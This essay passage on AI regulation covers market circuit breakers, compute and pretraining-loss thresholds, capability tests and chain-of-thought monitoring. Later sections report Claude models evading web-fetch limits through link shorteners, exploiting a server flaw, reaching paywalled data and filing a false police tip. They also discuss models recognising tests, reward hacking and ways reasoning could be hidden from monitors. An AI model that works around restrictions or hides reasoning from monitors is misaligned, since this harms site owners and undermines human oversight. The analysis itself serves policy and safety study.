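Trading can be paused without anyone knowing whether the fall began with a faulty program, a panic or a war. The pause gives people time to find out, cancel mistaken orders and raise money, which they cannot do while programs are trading in fractions of a second. A separate rule for individual shares, which regulators approved after the Flash Crash, keeps trades within a band around the average price of the past five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way. If trading in a share is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes.

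The market-wide breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The index ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, and never reached the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members had helped to run the system, and we can't know what would have happened without the halts. The US Federal Reserve was also taking emergency action that month. The figures are consistent with the halts having helped, but they are weak evidence that the halts prevented anything worse.

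A halt can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent. If traders expect trading to halt once the market has fallen 7%, those who want to sell have a reason to do so at 6%, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Hui Chen and colleagues showed in a theoretical model published in 2024 that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

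China may have provided a real example in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first day. Three days later it closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. The market might have fallen anyway, but the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell at once.

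Halts in some shares can also disrupt others. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. While a share was paused, traders struggled to value funds that owned it, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Separate limits on parts of a market can therefore create a new interaction between them, much as Perrow warned that safety devices can.

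A similar limit might have helped with Robodebt, which raised weekly cases from about 385 files to 20,000 letters. A rule that stopped the letters once they exceeded twice the usual number would have applied in the first week, and nobody would have needed to understand income averaging to enforce it. But the government wanted the increase, so the limit would have worked only if officials could not raise it themselves. It would also have missed a smaller scheme that issued 300 false debts a week for ten years. Such limits suit harm that is fast or unusually large, in systems that can safely be stopped. An agency can usually pause new debts safely, but pausing benefit payments would hurt the people the limit was meant to protect.

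### Acting early on incomplete evidence

Complexity science studies systems, such as ant colonies and financial markets, whose overall behaviour is hard to infer from their parts. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), legal scholars Kolt and Shur-Ofry and mathematician Cohen apply it to AI. They point out that AI systems can change the data used to train later ones, and that a minor defect in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it. They make three recommendations.

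First, regulators should be able to act early and across many organisations at once, because when harm spreads through a system, acting can do less good by the time the evidence is strong. Border closures, for example, do most good before anyone knows how dangerous a new disease is. Kolt and colleagues add that people checking cases by hand may be too slow, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its faults. Someone would then have to check the automated oversight too, and it could miss the same things as the systems it monitors.

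The second concerns the structure of rules, which should change in response to new information, as they do in some environmental management. Kolt and colleagues think broad standards that leave room for judgement may be better than detailed rules meant to cover every case. On this point they agree with Haldane and Madouros, who wanted fewer, more experienced supervisors with a shorter rulebook.

The third concerns the threshold for action. Kolt and colleagues would let a regulator tighten a safety standard based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They argue that delay can multiply the harm, while early safeguards often only add a cost. For example, if a fault affects 100 firms and the number doubles every week, it will affect 3,200 after five weeks.

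Whether this justifies early action depends on the chance of failure, which the regulator does not know. A $1 million safeguard that would prevent a $100 million failure is worth having if the chance of failure is above 1%, but the regulator may be unable to tell from interim results whether that chance is 2% or 0.2%. Regulators also receive many warnings, most of which will come to nothing. Acting on 200 of them at $1 million each would cost $200 million, which is worthwhile only if it prevents more than two such failures.

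Kolt and colleagues suggest concentrating oversight on systems with many connections to others. A faulty model in a closed setting can do only local damage, while the same model in a power grid might start a chain of failures. This is more useful than a general warning about complexity, because an inspector can list a system's connections. However, their case rests on analogies with pandemics and other networks, and they leave setting thresholds to future work.

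### Should regulators give up fixed risk categories?

In the December 2025 white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz goes further and argues that fixed categories, such as those in the AI Act, are the wrong basis for regulation because companies redesign their products around them, which moves the harm somewhere less visible.

In Paz's illustration, a regulator requires bias audits for high-risk hiring systems. A company responds by splitting its system into a filter, a recommender and a human review, each of which falls below the high-risk threshold. Every part passes its own check, but the whole process still discriminates.

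Suppose a hiring process has three stages, and each passes women at 90% of the rate for men. American regulators use 80% as a rough warning level, so each stage looks acceptable. Over all three stages, women pass at 0.9^3, or about 73%, of the rate for men, which is below the warning level. But an auditor can find this by testing the whole process, and a law can keep its high-risk category and require that test. This is a good reason to define the category by the final decision about the applicant, however many programs contribute to it.

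Paz would have regulators map the people, programs and incentives around a decision, simulate how companies might respond to a rule, and treat each rule as provisional, with a way to withdraw it. They would judge success by results for the people affected, since complete paperwork can hide a bad outcome. Paz says the hiring story reflects a repeatedly observed pattern, but names no real case. Few employers published audits under New York's hiring law, which gives some support to the idea that firms avoid falling into regulated categories but does not show that Paz's alternative would work better. Simulating the behavior of hundreds of firms also requires many assumptions, with little data to test them, a weakness Haldane and Madouros found in banks' models.

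### What would change on Monday morning?

Neither proposal includes a procedure, but the food assistance agent can serve as a test case. Under fixed categories, an inspector would confirm that the agent is high-risk, read its technical file and check that a caseworker can overrule it.

An inspector who followed Kolt and Paz would start by listing every program and office that a refusal passes through, including the housing and school-meals offices that receive it automatically. The inspector would then check how many people the whole process refused last week, how many appealed and how many won. If wrongful refusals had exceeded a level set in advance, the inspector would suspend automatic refusals that day and investigate afterwards. The inspector would also ask whether anyone had changed the language model since the last test.

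Most of this is ordinary good supervision, and much of it would work equally well for a table of rules. The real change is the authority to stop the system before anyone has explained the fault, and that authority needs a sensible trigger. If a tribunal hears 100 appeals a month and normally reverses 20 refusals, chance alone will produce 28 or more reversals in about 3% of months. A trigger at 28 would cause a false alarm in roughly one year out of three. A higher trigger would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real fault.

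### What continual revision costs

People can plan only if they know what the law will require. A company that spends three years developing a medical device may find that the standard has changed twice before it can sell the device. Large companies can employ staff to follow every revision, but small ones may leave the market. Paz blames this problem on risk categories, and provisional rules could make it worse. Broad standards also make planning difficult, since a company may learn what "adequate testing" means only when a regulator decides that its own testing was inadequate.

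Revising the rules also affects people who never read them. If an agency changes the test for benefits in April, two families with the same income may get different decisions because they applied a month apart. Each family needs to know which version applied, and a court hearing an appeal of an earlier decision needs the old version.

Rules that are easy to change may also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. Kolt and colleagues list the October 2023 US executive order on AI as an example of adaptable governance, and note that the next president revoked it in January 2025. They expected the EU's AI Act to be hard to amend, yet in 2026 the EU postponed most of its requirements for high-risk systems days before they were due to start. The delay benefited companies that had put off preparing, since those that prepared on time had already spent the money.

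Circuit breakers suggest a compromise. American regulators approved the price bands for individual shares in 2012 as a pilot, collected data, amended the scheme repeatedly and made it permanent in 2019. Yet on any given day, every trader could find out exactly which price would stop trading and for how long. An AI regulator could likewise publish its triggers, revise them on fixed dates and give notice of each change. Emergencies would still need faster action, but an emergency rule could expire after, say, 90 days unless the regulator published the evidence for keeping it.

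## How should general-purpose AI be overseen when its behaviour cannot be fully predicted?

Consequence-based oversight is difficult to apply to general-purpose AI because it depends on knowing how a system will be used. A benefits agency knows what its agent is for, so it can decide in advance how many reversed refusals should trigger a halt. The company that trained the agent's underlying language model cannot set such a threshold. The same model may also draft wedding speeches, summarise medical records and write control software for a water company, and the developer will never hear about most of these uses. A regulator who assumes the worst use will burden low-risk uses such as speechwriting, but rules based on a typical use will overlook the risks of the control software.

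Oversight based on complexity can't distinguish between general-purpose AI models, because by any reasonable measure they all belong in the strictest category, from a modest chatbot to the most capable model in the world. Inspection can't reliably separate them either, since researchers can find some features inside a network but can't show that a dangerous one is absent. Tests cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of just twenty tokens.

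American bank regulators postponed the problem by excluding generative AI from SR 26-2. In the European Union, anyone who applies a model to hiring or benefits has duties that depend on that use, and the company that trained the model has duties that depend largely on how much computing the training took. Three American states have passed laws that cover only developers.

### Counting operations

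Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required the makers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, its maker must also test it, including by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. The maker must then reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

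A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose such a risk. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model does not. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the stricter group based on its test results or number of business users. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

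For an ordinary language model, a good estimate of the number of operations is

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

because each weight takes part in about two operations when the network processes a token and about four more when training adjusts it. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold.

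The same model is well below the threshold in California. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report such dangers.

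New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure of 10^26 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

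None of these laws requires approval before release or specifies how safe a model must be. They mostly make each company write down its own precautions and follow them, which is the approach Coglianese favours where regulators cannot measure the result they want. Audits will help to show whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they will be less useful if those tests were poor.

### What training compute measures

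A great advantage of using compute, the amount of calculation needed to train a model, as a trigger for oversight is that developers can estimate it before there is a model to test. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities.

Training compute is a poor measure of complexity. If Meta had trained its network of 405 billion weights on twice as many tokens, the compute would have doubled, but the network would have had the same number of weights and been no harder for an inspector to trace.

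Training compute is more closely linked to danger, but that link is loosening. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the figures. So some of the most capable models of 2026 may fall below California's legal threshold for frontier models. The law still covers Anthropic, because a large developer that has trained even one frontier model must have a plan. But the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model, so an important advance could come without one, although in practice Anthropic publishes a report with every release. The European threshold is ten times lower and would cover any of these models that used between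 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

The gap will probably widen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will drop below the European threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months. Lawmakers could lower the threshold to keep up, but in four years the same ability would take only about 8 × 10^22 operations. The European Commission does not normally count a model trained with so little compute as general-purpose, and a threshold that low would cover many of the universities and small firms the rule was meant to spare.

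A company can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability using little compute. A model may become more dangerous after training if someone connects it to a browser or lets it work on a problem for longer.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the disclosure about Claude, because a company needs a lot of compute to find the methods that later make a model cheap to train. Compute therefore seems more useful for identifying which companies need oversight than for identifying which of their models need it.

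### Limits on how well a model predicts text

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure in November 2026. Called pretraining loss, it shows how well a language model predicts the next token at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning rewards it for such things as solving problems or writing working code. If p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

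loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + ... + ln pn) / n

A lower loss means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e^loss, so it conveys the same information, and in this case it is 2. This means the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

In the proposal that David Manheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Developers would therefore agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI to a specified standard. Wiener similarly argued in 1960 that people's understanding of a machine should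 keep pace with its performance.

A loss threshold catches improvements that a compute threshold misses, such as when a company finds a way to train a better model with the same number of operations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR called loss a natural measure to track.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. The first is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the measure of overall ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against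 a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress in between.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

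Even honest companies would get figures for loss per token that are hard to compare. Manheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word article equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the article into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.70 per token would stop only the second. Anthropic therefore has an interest in how this dispute ends. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would largely solve the problem, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could prepare such a text fairly easily.

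The last objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. For example, a program that rewards a model for finishing a task may reward it even when it uses a forbidden method.

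Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. If one of them then broke the agreement, or a rival stole the methods, AI ability could jump quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a start, mainly because a temporary delay leaves more time to prepare, but they prefer other ways of slowing development. They also note that nobody has said who would judge compliance. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" too, so the two companies' positions are closer than their exchange suggests, and neither company has a single number that would be enough.

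### Testing for dangerous abilities

The more direct approach is to test a model for dangerous abilities. Some developers publish safety plans that name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to give people with basic technical training enough help to make a weapon of mass destruction. A tester can compare how well novices do on a harmless stand-in for such a task with and without the model.

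Any rule of this kind depends on tests of ability, which the funder Open Philanthropy warned were not on track for the role that governments and companies expected them to play. Later evidence supports this warning. METR runs some of the most thorough of these tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show how much further its ability goes. Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had reached that point by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

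METR then examined whether Anthropic's models had reached the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. A stock-market circuit breaker works because every trader can see when the index has fallen 7%. By contrast, METR's specialists had extensive unpublished data and still could not say for certain, months later, whether the models had crossed Anthropic's threshold.

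### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts unintended actions Claude took on real websites into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real site when it should not have. It accessed data behind a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. A shortened link redirects to another address, so a filter that checks only the link itself does not check the final destination. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

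Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic describes the impact as minimal. It considers these actions much less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic's first search of its logs missed one of those incidents, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

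Whether these failures were unexpected depends on how specifically one describes them. Probably nobody planning an evaluation had listed a false murder tip as a possible outcome. By October, though, earlier incidents had made it obvious that a model under test might act on real systems. In the Therac-25 accidents, too, the hazard was foreseeable even though the exact sequence of events was hard to predict.

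Anthropic's response fits this reading. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. This blocks every route to a real website, including those nobody has thought of. It also makes the tests less informative, because customers give their agents live access and a model may behave differently on a copy of the web.

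The incidents do not show how often such things happen, since a handful of cases among millions of sessions could mean that they are rare or that the search missed many of them. But they do reveal a gap in the new laws. California's SB 53 generally limits critical safety incidents to those involving death, injury, a catastrophic risk or the theft of a model, so it would probably not have required Anthropic to report the false tip. Airlines and nuclear plants, by contrast, must report many events that harmed no one. Someone also has to read these reports, as Three Mile Island showed, but a regulator that is told only about disasters has no earlier reports to learn from.

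### Why METR thought the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that models are unlikely to be very good at acting without being detected, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. It also argues that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from any other unknown misalignment.

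Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

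The review is also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not remove anything, and METR did not change its conclusions.

If the review is right, the argument for safety will weaken with each more capable model unless monitoring or alignment improves. By contrast, a forklift manufacturer's evidence, about 3,000 encounters without a miss, stays valid as long as the warehouse stays much the same. That evidence also depends on the forklift's network being unable to tell a test from an ordinary shift. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test could pass any number of tests without giving any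 evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early for outsiders to "verify" safety at all. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might undermine human control, and good scores may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on the tests. Cotra wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that researchers can develop such methods. An auditor conducting an Illinois audit in 2028 may therefore still have no accepted standard to apply.

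### Reading a model's reasoning

Monitoring a model's written reasoning provides evidence that depends less on tests. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A second program can read these steps as the model works and raise an alarm if they include, for instance, a plan to get round a restriction. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written by researchers from several companies and institutes, describes this form of oversight as promising but fragile and says it will miss some misbehaviour. It urges developers to preserve the ability to monitor models this way.

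The argument covers only tasks hard enough that the model must use its written text as working memory. A network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete before it must write something down. A model does not need the text to reach an easy decision, so it can still write a misleading justification for one. The argument is therefore consistent with the finding by Simpson and colleagues that models write fluent legal justifications which do not follow the rule.

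Several developments could stop people from monitoring a model by reading its reasoning. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to leave out the objectionable parts. A new design might carry out intermediate steps in numbers that people can't interpret. Longer reinforcement learning might also turn the text into shorthand that people can't follow, since the reward depends only on the final answer. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring.

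The next results were encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were bad at changing their written reasoning when asked, for example to avoid a particular word. A model that cannot do this on request would presumably struggle to hide a plan from someone reading its reasoning.

By September, monitoring models by reading their reasoning looked harder. Safety researchers said that OpenAI's new model, Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability. Better pretraining and some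 design changes increased how much a model can do without writing any reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase how well a model can control what it writes. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they become more capable.

These results also complicate the argument about limits. A limit on pretraining loss would hold back a model's ability to reason without writing. But if companies did more reinforcement learning instead, as Kaplan expects, they might improve the model's control over what it writes, which could still make monitoring less effective.

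The two measures are imperfect, but they could spare regulators from having to decide whether a model is "explainable", which has been a problem with every legal definition of opacity so far. An inspector could give a model hard tasks, forbid it to write any reasoning and record how many it solves. The more it solves, the more reasoning it can do that nobody can read. A regulator could require developers to publish this figure with each release, and demand stronger safeguards as it rises. However, developers might then give up better designs because the reasoning in them is hidden.

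### The case for treating AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the starting point of much of this debate. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations had to learn how to use them. They expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and they argue that established safety methods will largely carry over. Audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and limits on what each program may access are options between letting a machine act alone and having a person check every output.

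Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model's developer is the right party to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference depends on who sends the email and to whom. Spam filters and banks have more of that context. They would therefore put effort into making society resilient to misuse. They oppose restricting advanced models to a few companies, partly because a flaw in one of those models would then affect everyone.

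On misalignment, they argue that an organisation will not give a system control over anything important until it has proved reliable on lesser tasks, so a program that dangerously misreads instructions would fail at those tasks long before anyone let it run a power station.

The October incidents partly support them. Anthropic dealt with the problem by restricting access, one of the oldest methods in computer security, and needed no new theory of how Claude works. But several of the incidents happened because an access restriction had failed. Unlike a faulty relay, an agent blocked by a safeguard may try another route, because its training rewards finishing the task. Engineers who protect computers from human intruders have always had to plan for this, so suitable methods exist. They come from security rather than ordinary reliability engineering, and engineers design them on the assumption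 that someone will keep finding new ways in.

The argument from reliability on lesser tasks is weaker. A good record applies only to the version that produced it, and a supplier may replace that version within a month. The record is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise when someone is testing it.

Slow adoption may not help where the risk is greatest, either. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to trust an agent, but a developer can use a new model for its own coding and research as soon as training ends. In its risk report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. Californian law requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this covers only frontier models, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations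 is exempt.
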